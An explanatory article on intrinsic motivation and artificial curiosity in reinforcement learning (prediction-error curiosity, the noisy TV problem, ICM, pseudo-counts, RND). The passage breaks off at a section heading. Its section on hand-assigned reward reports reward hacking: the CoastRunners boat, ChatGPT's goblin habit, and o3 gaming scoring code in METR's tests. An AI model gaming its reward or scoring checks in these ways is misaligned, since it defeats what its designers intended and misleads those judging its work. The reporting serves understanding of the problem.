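# Intrinsic motivation, artificial curiosity and interactional motivation as alternatives to hand-assigned reward in reinforcement learning

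## Reward and motivation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to act in ways that increase the long-run total. Usually a designer writes the reward for a particular task, such as scoring points in a game or keeping a simulated body upright. This hand-assigned reward works well when the designer can express success as a number and the agent has some success early on.

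Since the early 1990s, researchers have also studied rewards that don't depend on a task. An agent can be rewarded for encountering something it failed to predict, or for improving at a skill it wasn't assigned. This approach is called intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology, and its best-known form is artificial curiosity. Olivier Georgeon's later proposal, interactional motivation, gives the agent inborn preferences among its own interactions rather than a goal defined in the world.

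### The learning loop

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the field's simplest algorithms to Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", under which the tendency to produce an action grows stronger if a satisfactory state of affairs follows it. The modern version runs in discrete time steps. At step t the environment is in a state s, which describes everything that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. Researchers call this a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

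A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return. The agent may still do best by giving up a small reward now for a large one later.

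Much of the practical work is estimating the value function V(s), the return that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its current policy. Value often differs from immediate reward. For example, an early move in backgammon earns no reward but may help win the game forty moves later. Once the agent has a fair estimate of V, it can reinforce a move that leads to a state of higher value without waiting for the end of the game. Barto gives TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, as an example of a system that learned this way.

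Few agents see the whole state. A robot's camera shows one room of the house. The standard model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) lists its parts: the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward of the ordinary model, together with a set of observations, a function O(o | s′, a) for the probability of observing o on arriving in s′ after action a, and a starting distribution over states. The agent can keep a belief b, a probability for each state it might be in, and revise it by Bayes' rule after every step:

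b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that fit what the agent has just observed. In principle, this belief contains all the information the best policy needs, but computing the belief and the best policy is "wildly intractable", according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so working systems approximate them.

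In a POMDP, the reward is still a function of the true state, even though the agent cannot see that state. Whoever writes the function has to know things about the world that the agent does not. An intrinsic reward can depend only on the agent's observations, actions and memory.

### What goes wrong with hand-assigned reward

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the states, actions and transitions come with the environment, but somebody has to design the reward. In their example, a standard test in which a simulated body learns to walk, the reward adds terms for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts one for effort, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

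Designers can avoid such judgments by rewarding only the finished task, giving 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, but this makes reward sparse. An agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from, and most algorithms begin by acting more or less at random. If the goal lies at the end of one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four choices at each, random action finds it about once in a trillion attempts. The usual example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses rooms full of hazards and scores only by picking up an object or reaching an exit. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, call such environments almost impossible to solve with undirected exploration.

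Designers often respond with shaping, which means adding small rewards along the way. This takes expert knowledge, and sometimes the designer must already know the solution. Aubret and colleagues note that a good step-by-step reward for navigation requires the shortest path to the goal, which is what the agent was supposed to find.

Intermediate rewards can also be misspecified, so that the agent maximises its reward in a way the designer did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught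 fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI had used the game's existing score as the reward and assumed that it reflected success in the race.

DeepMind (2020) treats the boat example as a failure of shaping, because rewards given along the way can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), and the agent's only shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a long run these rewards cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The boat therefore gains nothing by circling in a lagoon, but the designer still has to find a Φ that helps it learn.

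OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger example from a much larger system ten years later. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of the model GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of those containing the word. OpenAI compared how its training rewards scored answers to the same problem with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited. Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to the habit transferring beyond that setting, helped by its reuse of model outputs as later training examples.

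A careful reader of the rules might have spotted the gap between points and racing that the boat exploited, but nobody could have predicted the references to goblins from a reward for playful style. The problem also extends beyond odd vocabulary. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run of one AI research task, where it could read the scoring code, compared with 0.7 percent of runs across a broader set of tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds no remedy so far that remains effective as models grow more capable.

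Intrinsic reward directly addresses the problem of sparse reward, because a quantity such as prediction error is available at every step. It is less clear how it affects misspecification. Intrinsic reward avoids the risk of specifying a task incorrectly because it does not specify a task at all, but a learning algorithm will still learn whatever behavior maximizes the reward, whether or not the designer intended it.

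### Where the idea of intrinsic motivation came from

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull explained motivation by drives. In his theory, hunger, thirst or pain signals a bodily deficit, behaviour that reduces the deficit grows stronger, and anything that regularly accompanies the reduction becomes rewarding too. Some animal behaviour did not fit this theory. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. Other experimenters found that rats would cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window.

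A follower of Hull could answer that exploration had become rewarding by association, since exploring animals find food. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this explanation. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to form the association. Second, a reward learned by association fades unless it is paired again with the original reward, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding.

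Some theorists added a drive to explore and a drive to manipulate objects. Robert White argued in 1959 that these did not fit the concept of a drive, because they met no bodily need, did not end in satisfaction, and might be something an animal sought to increase rather than reduce. White proposed a general motivation towards competence, meaning effective dealing with the environment. Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity make things interesting. He called these properties "collative" because each depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what one expected and what one sees. Berlyne thought that moderate amounts attract most, while too little causes boredom and too much causes confusion.

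A 1957 experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise shows why an animal's preferred level of complexity keeps changing. They put rats one at a time in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which looked much the same to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which made a busier, changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, but rats that first preferred the busier loop rarely switched. Dember and Earl concluded that experience makes a stimulus simpler for the animal, so it comes to prefer more complex ones. Later methods that reward an agent for its learning similarly lead it towards more complexity as it learns.

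Computer scientists usually borrow Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's 2000 definition of intrinsic motivation, which is doing something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation is doing something for an outcome separate from the activity. Psychology now borrows from AI research too. To clarify what psychologists mean by competence, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) use computational models of the kind that AI researchers built, and they find that the usual verbal definitions cover three different things.

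### Intrinsic does not mean internal

Motivation is intrinsic when an activity is done for its own sake, and internal when the reward arises within the agent. Engineers often read "intrinsic" as "coming from inside the machine", which Oudeyer and Kaplan call a confusion in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* They illustrate the difference with a child's homework. A child who works to escape punishment by its parents has a motivation that is extrinsic, because the homework serves a separate end, and external, because the parents supply the consequence. If the child works because it believes good marks will lead to the job it dreams of, the motivation is internal but still extrinsic. A child who enjoys mathematics as it might enjoy a video game is intrinsically motivated.

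Barto's analysis makes location even less useful as a test of whether a reward is intrinsic. In textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning, the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything outside that component, including the rest of the animal or robot. A reward that arrives from the environment in these diagrams can therefore come from inside the animal or robot. Food is in the outside world, but the signal that rewards eating comes from the animal's nervous system. On this view every reward signal, including extrinsic ones, arises inside the organism, though outside the part that learns from it. Similarly, some part of a program that plays for points has to turn the score on the screen into a reward.

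Oudeyer and Kaplan, building on Berlyne, call a motivation intrinsic if it depends on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. A reward for surprising readings on any sensor qualifies, but a reward for a full battery does not, even though it is wholly internal, because its formula assumes that one particular channel measures energy. Barto doubts that there is a clear boundary and sees a continuum instead. Eating contributes directly to an animal's evolutionary success, while play contributes through a long and uncertain chain of effects, and we call the rewards at play's end of the continuum intrinsic. Barto's account is more believable for animals, since nothing about evolution requires a clear boundary. For artificial agents, Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion has the advantage that anyone can check it by reading the reward formula.

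### Three families of intrinsic reward

Oudeyer and Kaplan also classified the possible reward formulas, first in *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007) and then in the later paper. They describe a robot as a set of sensory and motor channels whose values change over time, and they classify each formula by what it compares.

Knowledge-based rewards compare what the robot expected with what happened. If the robot's model predicts an event ẽ and the event e occurs, the simplest version pays in proportion to the prediction error:

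r = C · ‖ẽ − e‖

Here C is a constant. Other formulas in the family reward improbable events or a fall in the prediction error over time. Oudeyer and Kaplan also include the reverse formula, r = C / ‖ẽ − e‖, which draws a robot towards whatever it already predicts well. This reward meets their definition of intrinsic motivation but produces an agent that mostly stays put, so intrinsic motivation does not always lead to exploration.

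With competence-based rewards, a robot sets itself a goal, tries to reach it for a limited time, and measures its final distance from the goal. The reward may be that distance, which favours the hardest goals, or the reduction in distance since earlier attempts, which favours goals at which the robot is improving. Prediction and competence can differ widely, as when people forecast weather they cannot change. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity into reinforcement learning in 1991, holds that intrinsic motivation exists to improve an agent's model of the world, while Barto, who left the dispute open, argues that prediction is useful only because it helps with control.

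Morphological rewards compare channels with one another at the same moment. A reward for synchrony takes each pair of channels X and Y and computes a distance between them,

d(X, Y) = [H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)] / H(X, Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The reward is the sum of C/d over all pairs, so it is high when many channels move together, as they might when a robot waves its own hand in front of its camera. Nothing in this formula depends on what the robot has learned. The same situation stays equally attractive for ever, whereas in the other two families interest typically changes as the robot learns.

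The line between knowledge-based and competence-based motivation is not always clear. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify empowerment as knowledge-based because its formula comes from information theory, but it measures how much an agent's actions influence what it will later sense, which is closer to competence.

### Adding the two rewards together

Most systems that use intrinsic reward keep the task reward as well and add the two:

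r = r_ext + η · r_int

An intrinsic reward in this role is an exploration bonus, and η sets its weight. Aubret and colleagues give each term in the sum its own weight, while Yu and colleagues use weights λ and 1 − λ. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so only the ratio of the weights matters, and these forms are equivalent as long as the task reward has a positive weight.

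The ratio can strongly affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose that finding a key is worth 100 points and that wandering earns an average bonus of 0.5 per step. Over a thousand steps, ignoring discounting, wandering brings in 500 at η = 1, so the agent has little incentive to look for the key. At η = 0.01 it brings in 5, perhaps too little to get the agent out of the first room. The designer has to find a workable setting, usually by trial and error, so the reward still depends on a number chosen by hand.

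Adding a reward for surprise to the task reward also creates a theoretical problem. A task reward is normally a fixed function of what happens in the environment, but a reward for surprise shrinks as the agent learns, so the same event in the same place yields less reward on the tenth visit than on the first. Under Barto's wider notion of the environment, the state can include the agent's memories and its current model of the world, which makes the reward a function of the state again. That state is far too large to handle in full, so practical algorithms mostly have to work with a reward that changes over time.

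When r_ext is set to zero rather than just made small, points, goals and finishing lines no longer affect what the agent learns, and the weight η only rescales the intrinsic reward. Researchers may still record the score as a measurement, but any increase is a by-product of whatever the intrinsic reward favours. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* presents removing the extrinsic reward as a way to reduce the handcrafting of task rewards and a step towards a learner that does not depend on the task. The same paper classes intrinsic motivation as a kind of "engineered reward", and a formula picked by a designer may be no less hand-assigned than a score. The designer still influences the agent through that formula and through the sensors and actions the agent starts with.

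## Curiosity as prediction error

The oldest intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning is the agent's prediction error, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in a technical report of 1990 and a conference paper of 1991. Other researchers were already building programs that learned a model of their surroundings, several of them from the results of random actions. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) objected that random actions waste time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well. An agent rewarded for its model's errors would go where the model still had something to learn.

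### From surprise to boredom

Schmidhuber's agent has two parts that learn. The controller chooses actions, and the world model predicts what the agent will observe next. They interact in a loop:

1. The controller chooses an action.
2. The world model takes the current observation and the action, and predicts the next observation.
3. The environment returns the actual observation, and its distance from the prediction becomes the controller's reward.
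4. The world model adjusts itself to make a smaller error in similar situations.
5. The controller adjusts itself to choose actions that lead to large errors.

This is the simplest knowledge-based reward, with the next observation as the event to predict. In *Unsupervised Minimax*, Schmidhuber (2019) describes steps 4 and 5 as a game in which the controller maximises the same error that the model minimises. Once the model predicts some part of the environment well, the reward there disappears and the controller has to look elsewhere, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

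Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp, and that the agent observes 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. An untrained model predicts 0.5, so the first press gives a squared error, and therefore a reward, of 0.25. If the model moves halfway towards the right answer each time, it predicts 0.75 at the second press and 0.875 at the third, and the reward falls to 0.0625 and then to about 0.016. By the fifth press it is below 0.001. If the agent kept pressing the button forever, its total reward would be only a third, most of it from the first press.

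The controller needs no special learning algorithm for this. Barto quotes Schmidhuber's remark that the mechanisms of ordinary goal-directed learning also produce curiosity and boredom, with "no need for devising a separate system". In the first version, the model also estimated the size of its own error, and the controller learned action sequences that raised this estimate.

### Why a coin toss never becomes boring

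Now replace the lamp with a fair coin, and let heads count as 1 and tails as 0. If the model guesses p, its average squared error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

Learning can remove the second term by bringing the guess to 0.5. The first term stays at 0.25 however many tosses the model is trained on, so the agent keeps receiving 0.25 per toss even with a perfect model of the coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of tosses has a return of 25, compared with at most 1/3 for the lamp. An agent that maximises its long-run reward will therefore choose the coin, and a better learning algorithm will make it do so more reliably.

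Prediction error has an aleatoric part, which no amount of data can remove, and an epistemic part, which comes from what the model has not yet learned. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that a reward for surprise does not distinguish between the two. Measuring surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome does not help, because a random source with known probabilities still yields an average reward equal to its entropy, which is one bit per toss for a fair coin. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an environment that contains a random display and finds that an agent with this reward prefers to keep the display running, even when it learns nothing about the world from it. The preference persists as the discount factor approaches 1, so giving more weight to future rewards does not remove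 it.

Schmidhuber recognised the problem almost at once, warning in the 1991 paper on model-building that in a world with randomness the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he concedes that the original scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a model with a high error would improve. He later illustrated the failure with an agent stuck in front of a television that shows white noise, and researchers now call it the noisy TV problem. His remedy in the 1991 paper was to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself, which is the idea behind learning progress.

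### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Camera images make the problem harder, because almost every scene contains some detail that a model cannot predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the model has to predict every pixel, its error stays high, so the agent keeps getting a high reward for watching the leaves even though they don't affect it.

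Pathak and colleagues sort the causes of change in an agent's observations into three kinds: things the agent controls; things that affect it but that it cannot control, such as a vehicle driven by someone else; and things that it does not control and that do not affect it, such as moving leaves. They wanted a reward that ignored only the third kind. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) still rewards prediction error but measures it on a learned summary of the image.

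An encoder φ turns each input s, made up of the latest four video frames, into 288 numbers called features. An inverse model then looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took:

â = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

The agent has a record of its actions, so it can check these guesses without help from a person. For the guesses to be good, the encoder has to keep whatever reveals the action, such as how the walls shift when the agent turns, but it doesn't need to keep the leaves.

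A forward model predicts the features that will follow an action, and the error in that prediction gives the reward:

φ̂(s′) = f(φ(s), a)

r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η sets the size of the reward. The policy and both models learn together by minimising one sum:

−λ · E[Σ r] + (1 − β) · L_I + β · L_F

The first term is the policy's expected reward with its sign reversed, so a smaller value means more reward. L_I is the inverse model's error in predicting the actions, and L_F is the forward model's error, ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖². Pathak and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and β to 0.2, which gives the inverse model's error four times the weight of the forward model's. The inverse model also keeps the encoder from making prediction easy by giving every image the same features, which would reduce both the forward model's error and the reward to zero.

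The main test used VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. The agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and received a reward of 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. Pathak and colleagues compared A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, with and without ICM. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone scored 0 percent and A3C with ICM scored 100 percent. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent scored perfectly in 66 percent of runs, while A3C alone and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. The published curves come from three runs of each method, so "66 percent" probably means two runs out of three. As a check, the researchers also tried random numbers as the curiosity reward, and none of those agents reached the vest.

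Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40 percent of the image with white noise. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score on the 270-step task. The pixel-predicting agent, which had solved the task without the noise, did much worse.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received no reward from the game. It learned to get through more than 30 percent of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying early kept it in scenery it could already predict. It got no further than a pit 38 percent of the way through, which could only be crossed with a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent gets no curiosity reward for what lies beyond the pit until it has crossed once, so the problem of sparse reward returns there.

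Boredom caused a different failure on the third level. An agent trained only on the first level covered a mean distance of 319 on the third. After more curiosity training on the third level, its mean distance fell to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a certain point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

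ICM has since become a standard baseline. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) tested it as one of 20 intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly. A method that learns a set of distinct skills matched real flies best.

### A television in the maze

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which three of ICM's designers co-wrote, examined ICM's weaknesses, starting with how much the choice of features mattered. It compared raw pixels, ICM's inverse-model features, features from a network that learned to compress images, and features from a network with fixed random weights. Pixels did badly everywhere, but the random features did nearly as well as ICM's, which did better in only 55 percent of the Atari games.

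This weakens the original explanation of why ICM works. A random network cannot single out what the agent controls, so most of the benefit in these games must have come from something else. Burda and colleagues point out that frozen features give the forward model a steady target, and that Atari images may be simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters. The learned features did transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

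Burda and colleagues then tested a noisy TV in a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for getting there. Before the researchers added the TV, an agent with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the TV, along with an action that switched it to a random channel, drastically slowed learning with both inverse-model and random features. In long enough runs, the agents did sometimes learn to reach the goal consistently.

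ICM had passed the white-noise test in *Doom* because the noise appeared whatever the agent did. It revealed nothing about the agent's actions, so the encoder could discard it. The television caused trouble because the agent could change the channel. To recognise that the agent had done so, the inverse model needed features that showed the change on the screen, but the forward model could not predict which channel would come next. An agent can thus trigger an event without being able to predict its outcome, which undermines Pathak and colleagues' assumption that whatever an agent controls is worth predicting. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent in this position "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

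They add that the same trap can occur without true randomness. The order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but an agent that cannot see the order cannot reliably predict the next card. A model that is too simple for its environment has a similar problem. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the trap in their video games, so good scores in such games do not show that an agent is safe from it.

Other intrinsic rewards may have the same problem. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) found that neither novelty nor information gain identified the randomness of slippery ice as something experience could not reduce.

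### Better features, or an estimate of the noise

A designer who wants to keep prediction error as the reward can look for features that leave out the noise, or estimate the noise and subtract it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested examples of both in a simulation where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the range of positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

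Adding the noise reduced coverage with ICM's inverse-model features from 90.9 percent to 12.8 percent, the largest relative drop among the seven methods. This fits the television result, since the agent again triggered the noise itself.

Newer features have done better in a different test. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent whose features come from comparing observations across time visited every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy TV. The noise occupied a region of the grid, so the experiment did not test how the features would handle noise that the agent can switch on wherever it is.

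The second repair is the basis of AMA, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent. Its network makes two predictions, the next observation and the variance σ² around it, and the reward subtracts one from the other:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² − λσ²

For the fair coin with λ = 1, the average reward falls to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the network has learned the variance. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested AMA in a small world of connected rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded with plain squared error, but had almost no effect on the AMA agent.

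Hou and colleagues obtained much weaker results with AMA. In the car simulation it covered 33.0 percent of the cells without noise and 13.2 percent with it. They also tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. AMA's reward took about 400 steps to fall to zero for both kinds of pair, and until then an agent would have been drawn to the random ones. The network needs many examples to estimate a variance, and the agent has to spend time with the noise to collect them. Hou and colleagues were promoting a rival method based on learning progress, whose coverage fell only from 76.5 to 67.0 percent with noise. Each result in the car simulation rests on five runs.

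Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract the noise in another way. They start from the total improvement in the model's predictions over everything the agent has seen. If the error on one event falls from 5 to 3 and then to 2, the improvements are 2 and 1, which add up to the first error minus the last. Each visit should therefore earn the present error minus the error that will remain when training ends:

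r = e_now − e_final

Nobody knows e_final in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain just after each model update. Schmidhuber's first reward and ICM are the special case where e_final is set to zero, which is correct only if nothing in the environment is random.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the critic on a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell showed a pattern of 200 binary pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always showed the same pattern, while in the other half every pixel was set at random on each visit, with equal odds of 0 and 1. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's error on the half it could learn, where guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

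| How the agent chose its actions | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Reward for raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| Reward for error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Reward for error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent with the raw reward spent nearly all its time among the random cells, and its model ended up no better on the learnable half than a constant guess. This was far worse than acting at random. The critic's estimate came within 5 percent of the true noise level after 400 steps. The critic only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than learning what the cell will show. Its mistakes also tend to correct themselves. If it underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward there stays too high, so the agent returns and the critic gets another example to learn from.

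The grid was an easy test in other respects. It had no obstacles, so even random movement reached most of the learnable half, and the noise stayed in the same cells. Bhaskara and Wang leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

Their critic also treats anything the model is too small to learn as noise. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage because the agent then spends its time where its model can still improve. It also means that giving the agent a larger network changes which parts of the world it will explore, even though the reward formula stays the same.

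## Rewarding visits to rarely seen states

An agent can also ignore how well it predicts and reward itself for going where it has seldom been. The simplest way is to count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, its exploration bonus is

r_int = β / √N(s)

With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that in small environments a bonus of this form limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N does not guarantee this, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

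A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent keeps tossing the coin. After 100 tosses the agent has seen each face about 50 times, so the bonus is down to about 0.14, whereas the reward for squared prediction error stays at 0.25. But counting doesn't help with a television that never shows the same picture twice, because the agent sees every picture for the first time.

Most of the work on such bonuses used one test, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. To earn the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, explored by the "ε-greedy" rule, taking the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise. It scored 0 after 200 million frames (about 39 days of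 play at 60 frames a second), according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The average human score is 4,753.

### Counting images that never repeat

Bellemare and colleagues shrank each frame of the game to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey. This still allows about 10¹⁵⁹³ different images, and moving an enemy by one pixel produces a new one. The count of earlier visits to the current image is therefore nearly always zero, even in a room the agent has crossed many times.

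Their solution starts from a density model, which learns how probable each image is, given all the images seen so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to an image, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same image after training on it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ visits to this image out of n̂ in total, then

ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Substituting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second equation gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

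N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The result of this formula is called the pseudo-count. For an image that has appeared twice in 100 frames, ρ is 2/100 and ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula returns exactly 2. If ρ is 0.02 but one more viewing raises it only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. For the same ρ, the pseudo-count is higher when another viewing changes the model's estimate less. A good density model also gives a higher probability to images similar to those it has seen, so a familiar room with an enemy in a new place gets a high pseudo-count even though that exact image is new.

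Bellemare and colleagues used a model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, and added the bonus 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to DQN's reward. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with two for an agent without the bonus. Its average score reached 3,439 at 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

Besides adding the bonus, the researchers mixed the return that the agent actually obtained into its value estimates. Without this step, its performance quickly deteriorated. When they gave the same kind of bonus to A3C, the algorithm used in the *Doom* experiments with ICM, its average score was only 1,127 after 200 million frames.

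*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the pixel model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images more accurately. The method needs a model whose learning slows over time, as a running count does. Aubret and colleagues note that density models make the agent considerably more complex.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to measure novelty without estimating probabilities. Random network distillation (RND) works as follows:

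1. Before training begins, the designer creates a neural network f with random weights, called the target, and never changes it. It turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor f̂, receives the same image and tries to produce the same list.
3. The squared distance between the two lists becomes the bonus, r_int = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².
4. The predictor adjusts its weights to reduce its error on the images the agent has just seen.

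The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but the error in predicting them can measure novelty because a network usually makes smaller errors on images like those it was trained on than on unfamiliar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new examples of that digit fell as the number in the training set rose, so the error roughly indicates how many similar images the predictor has seen.

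RND still rewards prediction error, but the designer has chosen a predictable target. The target's output depends only on the current image, so the predictor doesn't have to model what happens next. If a coin is flipped repeatedly and its two faces always look the same, for example, the predictor has only two images to learn.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with an agent that had to predict random features of the next image. In their version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one. The comparison agent learned to step back and forth across the boundary between two rooms, where it could never tell which room it would be in next. It scored 400, while RND averaged 8,152 and PPO, the underlying learning algorithm, scored 2,497 without a bonus.

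A fixed target doesn't help when the images themselves keep changing. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze in which each piece of wall randomly took one of five colours at every step, so the agent was unlikely to see the same image twice. Touching a wall ended the episode, and the RND agent learned to avoid the walls. But it did not explore, because moving back and forth between two squares gave it a steady supply of new images.

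RND's score also depended on how Burda and colleagues combined the two rewards. The agent kept separate value estimates for the game's points and for novelty, and only the estimate for points stopped at "game over". If the novelty estimate had stopped there too, the agent would have had a reason to avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room. The agent could have exploited a points estimate that continued past "game over" by collecting an early reward, dying on purpose and collecting it again in the next game. Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999, which gave more weight to distant points, also greatly improved the score.

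One run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, for 17,500 points. Passing it was rare because of the keys. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys and walk past other doors that would give points immediately. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) calculates that finishing the level takes at least three keys and visits to at least 15 rooms. The novelty reward for keeping a key was too small to make up for the points lost by not using it. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that stretch across the whole level.

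They also noticed that after collecting the points it could reliably get, the agent often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus.

### Spreading visits evenly

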